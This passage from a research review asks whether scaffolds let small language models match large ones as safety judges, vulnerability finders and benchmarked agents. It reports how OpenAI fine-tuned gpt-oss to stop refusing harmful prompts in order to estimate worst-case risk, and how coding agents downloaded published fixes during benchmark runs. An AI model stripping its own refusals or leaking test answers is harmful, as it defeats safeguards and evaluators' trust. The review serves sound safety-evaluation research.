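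### Does the logic itself help?

Compiling a policy into code changes both the questions and how their answers are combined, so the gains could come from either. In one experiment, Mazza and Levi removed the invented cases, which lowered scores by 4 to 6 points on three tasks. They did not test the same questions without the code.

An older system gives the cleanest answer. Kang and Li (2024), in *R²-Guard*, start with existing models that give a text a probability for each category of harm and for "unsafe" overall. They then add hand-written rules such as "if it is self-harm, it is unsafe", each with a weight *w*. The system considers every combination of labels and multiplies the models' probabilities for that combination by e^*w* for each rule it satisfies. Suppose the models give "violence" 0.6 and "unsafe" 0.48, and the only rule is "violence implies unsafe", with a weight of 1:

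| Violence | Unsafe | Models' probabilities | Factor from the rule | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.48 | 2.718 | 0.783 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.48 | 2.718 | 0.522 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.52 | 1 (rule broken) | 0.312 |
| No | No | 0.4 × 0.52 | 2.718 | 0.565 |

The new probability of "unsafe" is the sum of the two "unsafe" rows divided by the sum of all four, 1.305/2.182 = 0.60. This puts the text above a cut-off of 0.5, which it would not have reached otherwise.

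Kang and Li compared this with taking the highest score from the same category models. Averaged over six datasets, the rules raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.816 to 0.869. This measure is 1 when a judge ranks every unsafe text above every safe one. A judge can't improve it just by flagging more, so the gain shows that the logic helped. On harmful prompts disguised to get past filters, detection rose from 74.7% to 98.7%, but that test is less convincing because it contained no harmless prompts. A judge that flagged everything would have scored 100%, and a rule like the one in the table can only raise the probability of "unsafe".

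In *PL-Guard*, Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026) held the model constant instead. Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, wrote replies to 200 harmful and 250 safe prompts, then checked them in different ways. In the rule-based version, it gave a probability for each of 16 statements, such as "the response refuses". ProbLog, a programming language for logic with uncertain facts, combined these probabilities, and Phi-3 revised its reply if a rule's probability was above 0.5.

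| Method | Harmful prompts it helped with (of 200) | Safe prompts it refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 44 | 5 |
| Policy in the prompt | 0 | 83 |
| Phi-3 as a plain judge | 12 | 13 |
| Phi-3 with statements and rules | 1 | 36 |

The rules prevented 11 more harmful replies than the plain judge but caused 23 more refusals of safe requests. That may be worthwhile where a harmful reply is much worse than an unnecessary refusal. The result is weak evidence of better judgment, because a stricter cut-off for the plain judge might have had a similar effect, and Chatterji and colleagues did not test one. More detailed rules helped a little. With only 4 statements, the system helped with 4 harmful prompts and refused 41 safe ones, and increasing the number of statements from 16 to 24 changed nothing.

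Individual cases show how the logic passes on the model's mistakes. When a user asked how to blow up a balloon, Phi-3 at first refused. It then rated "the response refuses" at 0.867 and "the context is benign" at 0.621. Their product, about 0.54, was just over the cut-off, so the system correctly told the model to answer. Another user asked how to get someone else's official record. Phi-3 put the probability that the request was harmful at 0.060 and the probability that the reply was harmful at 0.107. The product was 0.006, so the system left the reply alone. The benchmark counts this as a failure, although the reply mostly directed the user to the proper government office, which many people would consider safe.

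Rules can also reduce false alarms when a policy is long. In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) used GPT-4o to turn policy documents into logical rules for checking the actions of web agents. The system retrieves only the rules relevant to the current action and weights them by importance instead of treating every apparent violation as decisive. Its accuracy was about 90% to 92%, with false alarms on 4% to 6% of safe cases. When GPT-4o checked every rule separately and any violation was enough to flag the action, accuracy was about 82% and false alarms rose to 15% to 18%. An OR rule over many questions usually raises false alarms in this way. ShieldAgent also had moderation tools, a memory of earlier checks and two fine-tuned models, and its main comparisons do not separate their effects from those of the logical rules.

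### Rules that need no reading

Extraction errors disappear when the facts are already in a database. An airline's software can compare the name on a ticket with the name of the customer who wants to cancel it, and no model has to read anything.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined the policies for three kinds of agent (customer service, an in-car assistant and medical records) and found that code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Simple checks were enough for 88 of those. On the customer service benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 52% to 20%, but a check inside the booking software can rule out a forbidden cancellation whichever model is in use. Hong and colleagues report that such checks did not reduce the share of tasks that agents completed, and sometimes raised it.

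The 74% applies to rules that were already precise, including the medical rules, which a language model had generated. The researchers reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Of these, 49 gave the agent no safety rules, and 19 gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", which code can't enforce until someone decides what they mean.

The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. One forbids an agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could make this enforceable by blocking compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". A customer who wrote "I want my money back" would then get nothing, so the precise rule is easier to check but no longer means the same thing as the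 original.

### Has the scale only moved to the builder?

A sceptic could say that the scaffolds in these experiments do not replace a large model, because a large model did the difficult thinking when it wrote them. The results of Qian and colleagues support this objection. In three of their best runs, which scored 0.88 to 0.91, code answered 98% to 100% of the questions and GPT-5.4-mini did almost nothing. Those scores therefore mostly measure the programs that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote. Scaffolds by Opus 4.7 also scored higher when it put more reasoning into building them, averaging 0.711 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.856 at its highest.

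But some of the gain did not require a stronger model. When GPT-5.4-mini wrote its own scaffolds, its average rose by 0.19, half the gain from GPT-5.5's scaffolds. On these tests, the scaffold that people designed did better than any that a model wrote.

The main reply to the objection is that the builder costs money only once, while a large judge costs money on every message. Mazza and Levi estimate that their compiled programs cost 9 to 47 times less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, excluding compilation. Suppose compiling a policy costs $200 and a large judge costs one cent per message. A program that is 9 times cheaper to run would recover the cost of compiling it after 22,500 messages, or just over two days for an organisation that screens 10,000 a day.

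The reply is even stronger where privacy is the reason for using a small model. The office could send clause 7 and some invented emails to a large model on another company's servers and get a scaffold back without sending any real messages. The builder needs labelled examples, but Mazza and Levi started with only 39 to 103 per task.

So the objection is right about where the ability comes from, but it doesn't undermine the practical case for scaffolding when a policy is stable and applies to many similar messages. The case is weaker when new kinds of message keep appearing. A large judge can apply the policy's purpose to an unfamiliar message, while the scaffold has only the questions its builder thought to include. The builder may also misread the policy. In Mazza and Levi's system, the same model wrote the program and labelled the invented cases, so only the examples that people had labelled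 could reliably expose such a misreading.

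## Can small models in a scaffold find the software flaws that a frontier model found?

Small models in a scaffold can find some of these flaws. In one scaffold, a model with 27 billion parameters found about as many as leading commercial models did. But there is no good evidence that a model under 10 billion parameters can match a frontier model at this, and small models can easily raise so many false alarms that the real flaws are hard to pick out. In the experiments described so far, someone had usually chosen the text, claim or action to judge. Nobody can do that when the task is to find unknown flaws in an operating system with millions of lines of code.

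### Anthropic's claim and AISLE's reply

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its scaffold. The model first rates every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting flaw. Separate agents then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. They read the code, run the program to test for suspected flaws and write a report, and a final agent checks whether the reported flaw is real and important. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects memory errors as the program runs, which filters out imagined ones. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and found a 27-year-old flaw and several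 dozen other findings.

Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of the security firm AISLE, replied within two days. AISLE sells an AI system that finds and fixes software flaws and can use any developer's models. It therefore gains if buyers believe the system matters more than the model, while Anthropic gains if they believe the model matters more.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026), Fort gave eight cheaper models the code behind two software flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, where a function copies part of a network message into a fixed amount of memory without checking that it fits. All eight models flagged it, including GPT-OSS-20b, which uses 3.6 billion of its 20 billion parameters at a time.

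The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. It depends on two conditions that look incompatible but can both hold when very large numbers wrap around. Only GPT-OSS-120b explained it fully, and Kimi K2 explained part of it. Qwen3-32B had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust. The ranking changed again on a short Java program that looks unsafe but isn't. GPT-OSS-20b got that right, while GPT-OSS-120b and many frontier models got it wrong.

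### Isolated code

The main objection was that Fort had already done the searching. The models received the relevant function with some background, and the prompt for the OpenBSD flaw included an instruction to consider wraparound. Fort acknowledges that this makes the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan.

*Needles and haystacks* (2026), from Semgrep, another company that sells code scanning, tested how much isolating the relevant function mattered. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, received the whole file and a plain request to find the flaw, eight times for each of the two flaws. They named the right function as their main finding in only three of the 80 runs. When the prompt contained just the FreeBSD function, the three commercial models recognised the flaw in all 24 runs, and the open model Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven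 of eight. Both large and open models therefore usually failed when given the whole file, although Semgrep did not test Mythos.

Tools did not solve the problem either. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave models the right file for each of six flaws linked to Mythos, along with tools for searching the code. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 attempts, Claude Opus in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. Kimi K2 submitted 21 candidate flaws along the way. The models often settled early on something plausible elsewhere in the file. (David and Gervais label the Claude model as Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to a version from May 2025, so its score may say little about newer models.)

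Fort answers that a good scaffold isolates the code automatically. This is fair, since Anthropic's scaffold also directs each agent to one file. A program could even give a model every function in turn, including the flawed one. But the model would also judge every function without a flaw, so the results would be usable only if it rarely raised false alarms.

### A judge that always answers "vulnerable"

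A reader, Chase Brower, gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the vulnerable and patched versions. All six flagged the vulnerable version every time, but they also raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs on the patched version. On that version, GPT-OSS-120b was right all three times, Qwen3-32B twice and Codestral once, while GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 were wrong every time.

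Suppose that a share p of functions is vulnerable, and that a judge flags a share s of the vulnerable functions and a share f of the safe ones. The chance that a flagged function is really vulnerable is

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

If the judge always answers "vulnerable", then s and f are both 1, and the formula gives p. The flag carries no information, because the chance of a flaw is the same after the flag as before it. If 5 functions in 1,000 are vulnerable, the judge flags all 1,000 and someone still has to find the 5. A flag is also uninformative whenever s equals f, even if both are low. The FreeBSD test that all eight models passed could not have detected a judge that always answers "vulnerable", because the test contained no safe code.

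The six models together had s = 1 and f = 0.67, which would raise the chance of a flaw from 0.5% to only 0.75%. This somewhat understates how well they would do on ordinary code, because patched functions resemble vulnerable ones much more closely than most safe code does. Specialised detectors also struggle with patched functions. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) describes detectors that rate the patched function as more likely to be vulnerable than the original, mainly because patches tend to make functions longer and the detectors have learned to associate length with flaws.

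### Scanning a whole operating system

In *System Over Model* (2026), Fort then built a scanner to test whether cheap models could find flaws in code that nobody had picked out for them. The scanner works in three steps. In the context step, a model writes a briefing on each file, such as where outside data enters and which areas of memory have a fixed size. In the scan step, a model gets the file with its briefing and examples of common flaws, and lists possible flaws. In the triage step, a cheap model acts as a sceptical reviewer and examines each possible flaw over several rounds, with a text search over the rest of the code. A further model call makes the final decision.

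Fort first tried the scanner on files with known flaws in FreeBSD and OpenSSL. The FreeBSD file had 1,653 lines. The main scan later found a previously unreported 26-year-old networking flaw, and Fort then tested all six models on it too, with the results included in the table. Each model had three runs per flaw, except GPT-OSS-120b, which had four on the networking flaw. The "patched" column shows how many runs correctly did not report the flaw after it was fixed.

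| Model | FreeBSD flaw found | Patched version passed | 26-year-old networking flaw found | OpenSSL flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3/3 | 3/3 | 4/4 | 2/3 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 1/3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |

With a single prompt, GPT-OSS-20b wrongly reported a flaw in the patched function every time, but in the scanner it correctly reported none in the patched file every time. However, it found the real flaw in the unpatched code in only two of three runs, down from all three. The triage probably explains much of both changes, though the models also received a whole file instead of one function.

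For the OpenSSL column, Fort chose the flaw that the scanner detected most reliably. AISLE's own commercial system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Fort discusses 12 of them and reports that the scanner detected only a handful reliably. Some of the others were not found by any model.

The main scan used GPT-5.4-nano for every step and covered about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel, or 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings remained after triage. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the security team began investigating the 26-year-old networking flaw in the table.

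All of Fort's experiments that weekend, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model calls. That is remarkably little for finding real flaws in a mature operating system, though it excludes the cost of review. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 were real, and nobody seems to have checked the hundreds below them. A stronger AI and a person did the last and hardest part of the judging, so the small models did not produce this result alone.

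### What three runs can show

A model with a true success rate r succeeds three times out of three with probability r³. That probability is 2.5% when r is 29%, so three successes in three runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 29% by the usual 95% standard. Two successes in three runs are compatible with any true rate from 9% to 99%. Showing that a model's true rate is above 90% would take 36 successes in a row.

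Most of the differences between the models in the table therefore can't be interpreted. If two models each have a two-in-three chance of finding a flaw on any run, and each is run three times, one will beat the other by at least two runs about 19% of the time. GPT-5.4 beat GPT-5.4-nano by that much on the OpenSSL flaw. The scores also don't show that any small model matches GPT-5.4.

Three correct results on patched code are equally weak evidence, since they are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 71%. A whole-kernel scan needs a far lower rate. If the scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 files, it would raise 350 false alarms. If 20 files contained a flaw of the kind it can find and it caught 14 of them, only 1 in 26 flagged files would contain a real flaw. Raising that share to half would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.04%. To demonstrate that rate by the same 95% standard,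 the scanner would have to check about 9,200 safe files without a false alarm.

Sorting the findings by confidence lets reviewers read only the top of the list. If the scanner gives real flaws higher confidence than false alarms, the top 40 can be worth reading even when most of the full list is wrong.

### Outside reruns of the scanner

In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security trainer clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two open models that fit on one consumer graphics card. Neither model's first run reported the known flaw. Gemma-4-31B invented a length check that the code does not contain. GPT-OSS-20b found the flaw, but the scanner dropped it because the model's triage votes were split.

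A single run would have given the wrong impression of both models. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 further scans of the file, and GPT-OSS-20b's triage kept it in 11 of 14.

Repetition did not fix the false alarms. Gemma's first run left 30 findings marked valid. clearbluejar read all of them and found one real defect, unrelated to the known flaw. If the rest of the kernel were similar, 29 false alarms in 50 files would become about 20,000 in 35,000 files. clearbluejar then added a step in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point where an attacker could reach it. That cut the 30 findings to 5, and the step kept the known flaw in all five trials where clearbluejar supplied it. This is good evidence that a better scaffold can remove false alarms without a larger model, but 5 findings per 50 files would still mean 3,500 for the whole kernel.

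### Tests since June 2026

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by an independent research organisation, concludes that it is unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws on a fixed budget. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations with access to Mythos rose to 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the organisations may just have searched more. Epoch AI thinks Mythos's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter. If so, single-function tests like Fort's measured the part of the task where frontier models are least ahead.

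Direct comparisons with Mythos are few and hard to interpret. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed curl flaws. But AISLE's commercial system combines proprietary models with specially trained open ones, so its success is little evidence of what small models can do. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos*, Mythos came 15th of 17 at finding known cases of one kind of access-control flaw, behind an open model. However, Semgrep scored Mythos differently from the rest, and Mythos was searching for many other kinds of flaw at the same time.

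In *Will It Mythos?* (2026), a post on the blog *I've done some things*, an independent developer tested models on nine flaws that Mythos had found, giving each model the right file but no hints. A Gemma 4 model that uses only part of its parameters at a time found four, as many as GPT-5.5. However, Gemma had extra attempts because its software kept crashing, and most models had only one attempt per flaw, which the developer warns is too little to prove anything. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested models on flaws in four web plugins. Detection rates ranged from 30% to 70%, and the small, self-hosted open Qwen models did worse overall than the frontier models, although they did better on one plugin.

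In August, Niels Provos, who had added the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, wrote for APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, about another scaffold. One agent uses a shared journal to direct several specialised agents, which run code to confirm suspected flaws. With GLM 5.1, an open model run on its developer's servers, the scaffold found a previously unknown 18-year-old flaw in a widely used library. A smaller version of Qwen 3.5 could not run the workflow. Fort's scanner requires much less of a model because software fixes the order of the steps.

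### The same scaffold for small and large models

The fairest comparison gives every model the same scaffold and tests it on code whose flaws are not yet public. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) reports such a comparison for 24 set-ups on a real codebase of about 150 candidate files. Pattern matching selected the files, each model investigated them and reviewed its own findings, and a separate process checked what remained. The table shows averages over two runs for seven of the set-ups.

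| Model | Confirmed security flaws per run | False or unconfirmed reports | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| Qwen 3.8 (27 billion) | 96 | 8.8% | $0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | 55.5 | 20.7% | $0.23 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

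The 27-billion-parameter Qwen found about as many flaws as GPT-5.6 Sol, with somewhat more false reports. This is the best evidence that a fairly small model can perform about as well as frontier models when all of them have a scaffold. But Gemma, which is slightly larger than Qwen, found less than a quarter as many flaws, so neither size nor the scaffold explains Qwen's result, which is probably due to its training. The 24 models tested did not include Mythos or any model known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters.

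Galea Curmi and Wilde also varied the scaffold for four models, comparing a minimal prompt with detailed instructions plus a map of how the code's functions call each other. Gemma's average rose from 13 flaws to 25.5, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 80. The weaker model gained more, as in Qian and colleagues' scaffold-writing experiment, but still found far fewer flaws. The map helped only Gemma. The other three models found more flaws with the detailed instructions alone, and the difference was large for GLM-5.1 (71.5 without the map, 42 with it).

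The most productive model found 60% of the 265 confirmed flaws over its two runs, and 38 were each found by only one model. A cheap model can therefore be useful alongside an expensive one even if it is worse overall.

### Finding a flaw and judging selected code

*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) provides the main test of a model within this report's size limit for small models. The researchers, who work for the security firms Cyrex and Deus Rex, use their 4-billion-parameter decision model, Intern-Decision-4B, only to sort a list.

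Ordinary code searches a project's history for fixes that added a safety check in one place but not in a similar place nearby. It also looks for risky patterns, such as a copy whose length depends on outside data. The model then scores each candidate function on two questions, including whether the function handles untrusted data. Stronger AI agents and people examine the top-ranked functions, and a finding counts only if it causes a crash that AddressSanitizer detects.

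By itself, the small model is poor at telling vulnerable code from safe code. It scores a randomly chosen vulnerable function above an unrelated safe one 73% of the time, but above its own patched version only 56% of the time, where 50% is chance. When one fix changed a single term in a loop condition, the score fell only from 0.307 to 0.294. A 27-billion-parameter decision model did no better on patched code. With an ordinary cut-off of 0.5, the small model flagged 15% of vulnerable functions and 6% of safe ones. If 1 function in 200 were vulnerable, about 1 flag in 80 would be correct.

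To measure the whole search, De Wachter and colleagues restored 75 projects to the state they were in just before the repair of a publicly known flaw. They then counted how many of those flaws survived each step:

| Step | Flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Flawed function is in the code that the scaffold can search | 72 |
| Search code flags the function | 29 |
| Function survives the limit on candidates per project | 18 |
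| Model ranks the function in the project's top 25 | 16 |

A test of selected code measures only the scaffold's last step, where the small model kept 16 of 18 flaws. Random order would have kept about 11, because the lists were short. Overall, the scaffold put 21% of the flaws where a reviewer would see them. A perfect model in the last step would have added only two more. Most of the losses came earlier, when the search code had no pattern for the flaw or the limit on candidates removed it. A frontier model that reads the project and decides where to look might avoid some of those losses, and so might better search code.

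The scaffold was still useful at scale. It searched more than 4,000 projects on three desktop machines and led to 187 confirmed memory flaws. De Wachter and colleagues did not record what the stronger agents and human reviewers cost, so it is unclear whether the cheap search lowered the total cost of finding each flaw. They also found nothing in the mature, heavily tested code they searched, such as cryptography and font libraries. Some of Mythos's best-known finds came from that kind of software, including a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that years of automated testing had missed.

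## What should a capability test measure when the scaffold does part of the work?

A capability test should measure the combination of model and scaffold that people will use. Testing the model alone can greatly underestimate what it can do with a scaffold, while a carefully tuned scaffold can produce a score too high to expect in other settings. To show whether scaffolding replaces scale, a test must also give the large model a scaffold, which many experiments don't do.

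### Scores that are too low or too high

*SWE-bench Pro* is a test in which models repair real software. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on it in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). Anyone who saw only the first score would underestimate the model by 9.5 percentage points.

A scaffold can also raise a score by leaking the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of customer-service agents in which the official scaffold includes worked examples that overlap with the test questions. Tools can leak answers too. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Liu and Han first gave coding agents web access, and the agents downloaded the published repair in 71% of runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut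 off the network.

Even without a leak, a scaffold can fit one test too closely, as with the rules that Qian and colleagues' builders wrote for BigToM's question templates. Models can also become too dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when run in another.

### Why the fourth score matters

Suppose a team tests two judges on 1,000 messages that were not used to build the scaffold. The invented scores below are the percentages of correct verdicts.

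| | Bare | Scaffolded |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 62 | 81 |
| Large model | 79 | 90 |

The large model scores 9 points higher than the small one when both have the scaffold. Without the large model's score with the scaffold (bottom right), the scaffold would seem to have replaced scale, because the small model with it beats the large model without it, 81 to 79. The experiments with debates and harm trees both lacked a score for the large model with the scaffold.

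The scaffold narrowed the gap by the small model's gain minus the large model's gain:

(81 − 62) − (90 − 79) = 8 points.

If the large model had scored 98 with the scaffold, the gap would have stayed at 17 points and the scaffold would not have substituted for any scale. If it had scored 80, the two models would be nearly level. The other three scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which is true.

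Whether the scaffold brings the small model closer to the large one also depends on how the team expresses the gap. It fell from 17 points to 9 because the scaffold removed about half of each model's errors. But the small model went from making 1.8 times as many errors as the large one to 1.9 times as many. By that ratio it is no closer, which matters to a team that cares about the number of missed violations.

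Each of the four scores also varies by chance. If each score comes from a separate sample of 1,000 messages, the 95% interval around the 8 points is about 5 points either way. With 200 messages per score, it is about 11 points either way, so the team could not tell whether the scaffold had narrowed the gap.

Some decisions need fewer scores. An office that can't send messages to another company only needs to know whether the small judge in its scaffold is good enough. A buyer choosing between that system and a large model without a scaffold can compare the two directly. Neither result supports a general claim that structure replaces scale.

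### Running the comparison fairly

1. Split the labelled cases in two. The people or models who build the scaffold tune it on one part and see nothing of the other, the test set, until they have finished.

2. Put the same effort into both models. A prompt written for one model can handicap another, as probably happened to o4-mini in Putta and colleagues' scaffold. A shared scaffold isolates the effect of the model, while giving each model the scaffold that suits it best is closer to what a buyer would do. A thorough test includes both.

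3. Freeze the scaffold before the test and record its version. Liu and Han note that popular coding scaffolds have more than two releases a day. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends also reporting the model version, the permitted tools, the rules for retries and time limits, and the number of tokens used.

4. Set equal budgets. If the scaffold makes ten calls per message, the bare model should get ten calls too, with a majority vote. Otherwise the extra computation might explain the whole improvement. Equal numbers of tokens favour the large model, whose tokens cost more to produce, and equal spending favours the small one, so the choice needs stating.

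5. Run every combination on the same test cases, then run each again without changing anything. In *The Double Measurement Confound*, one unchanged rerun scored 0.867 where the first run had scored 0.733, a difference of two tasks out of 15.

6. Count missing answers separately from wrong ones. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, found that scaffolds usually differed more in how often the model produced an answer than in how good its answers were.

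### How far scaffolds move scores

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and writing a report based on it. Code checked the finished files. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the models in three of the scaffolds.

| | OpenCode | Claude Code | Goose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.0 | 71.6 | 71.5 |
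| Kimi K3 (2.8 trillion parameters) | 69.5 | 60.0 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3.8 (27 billion) | 65.1 | 61.7 | 25.9 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion) | 59.3 | 59.0 | 52.7 |

Scores on the best and worst of the seven scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the ten models, and by 39.2 points for Qwen. Yao and colleagues trace some of Qwen's failures to tools that didn't suit it and to runs in which it reasoned about the work but never produced the files.

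Kimi K3 has about 100 times as many parameters as Qwen, but Qwen was slightly ahead in Claude Code. Kimi led by 4 points in OpenCode and by 41 in Goose. Someone who tested the models only in Claude Code might conclude that scale no longer mattered. Each combination ran only once, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

Liu and Han measured how much of this variation is due to chance. They ran seven models in three coding scaffolds and repeated runs without changing anything. On 45 hard repair tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. A test with so few tasks detects a true difference of a dozen percentage points only about half the time. On a larger set of 445 tasks, two scaffolds differed by no more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons.

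Some effects were too large to be chance. On the larger set, Qwen3.8 scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, apparently because OpenCode doesn't continue a reply that reaches the length limit. OpenCode had been Qwen's best scaffold in *Harness-Bench*, so a scaffold that suits a model on one set of tasks may be the wrong choice on another.

*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, October 2026) found that a scaffold can affect judging and acting in opposite ways. The study tested five models, each in a scaffold associated with its own model family and in a simple shared one. In 570 cases, the model had to gather evidence with tools before deciding whether to act, for example by confirming that a charge was a duplicate before refunding it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its own scaffold than in the shared one (57.9% against 53.5%), while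 GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower (28.6% against 35.4%). The other three models scored 2.8 to 4.7 points higher in their own scaffolds, but those differences could be due to chance.

In another 86 cases, the models only had to judge whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. GLM scored 97.7% in its own scaffold and 77.9% in the shared one, a gap too large to explain by chance even with so few cases. DeepSeek scored 96.5% and 83.7%. GLM's own scaffold made it worse at acting but much better at judging, so its score on one task would have been a poor predictor of its score on the other.

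### Do weaker models gain more?

The evidence is mixed on whether scaffolds help weaker models more. In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less across scaffolds (rank correlation of −0.76), which suggests that weaker models depend more on the right scaffold.

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted the same pattern before testing five large commercial models, but didn't find it. GAIA's questions require a model to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across three scaffolds, more than the smaller Claude Sonnet's or Haiku's. That figure excludes runs affected by a software fault. If those runs count as failures, Opus's gap is 14 points and Haiku's is the largest of the three models. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain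 some of the gap.

*MedicalHarness* offers a way to separate these effects. Wang, Zhao and Ding ran five open models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, and divided each average score into

overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + run-to-run variation.

The 8 points in the invented table measure the interaction, which shows whether a scaffold works better with some models than with others. The scaffold effect and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation in scores. No scaffold was best for every model and task.

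How much the scaffold affects model rankings depends heavily on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement, and found 0.85 on one benchmark and 0.15 on another. A four-score comparison on coding tasks may therefore not predict the result for content moderation. These studies tested whole agents, and none included a model known to have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so they provide little direct evidence about small judges.

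### Looking for a model's best performance

Capability elicitation is the attempt to find the best performance a model can reach, often before its developer releases it. Testers do this to avoid missing a dangerous ability that a skilled attacker would later bring out. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists the main methods: better prompts, access to tools, choosing the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. The institute's checklist requires a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report both failed and successful attempts.

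A fair comparison of two models should put equal effort into eliciting each one's capabilities, but an assessment of how dangerous one model is should use any method available to an attacker. That assessment depends on the attacker's resources, since a criminal with one computer and a government agency can get different performance from the same model.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone could download and change it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. They assumed the attacker had technical experts and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

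They first trained the model to stop refusing harmful prompts, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions, including ones about errors deliberately placed in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions that require breaking into a system to find a hidden text.

The released model scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer, while the retrained version outscored human experts. The zero therefore measured the released model's willingness to answer rather than its knowledge.

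Overall, the retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. In separate biology tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

Structure alone seems to have added little. Majority voting over repeated answers did not improve the two biology scores the researchers tried it on, and a brief attempt at cybersecurity scaffolding was "minimally effective". But a brief attempt is weak evidence about what scaffolds can do, and the many people who later built scaffolds around gpt-oss had far longer to work on them.

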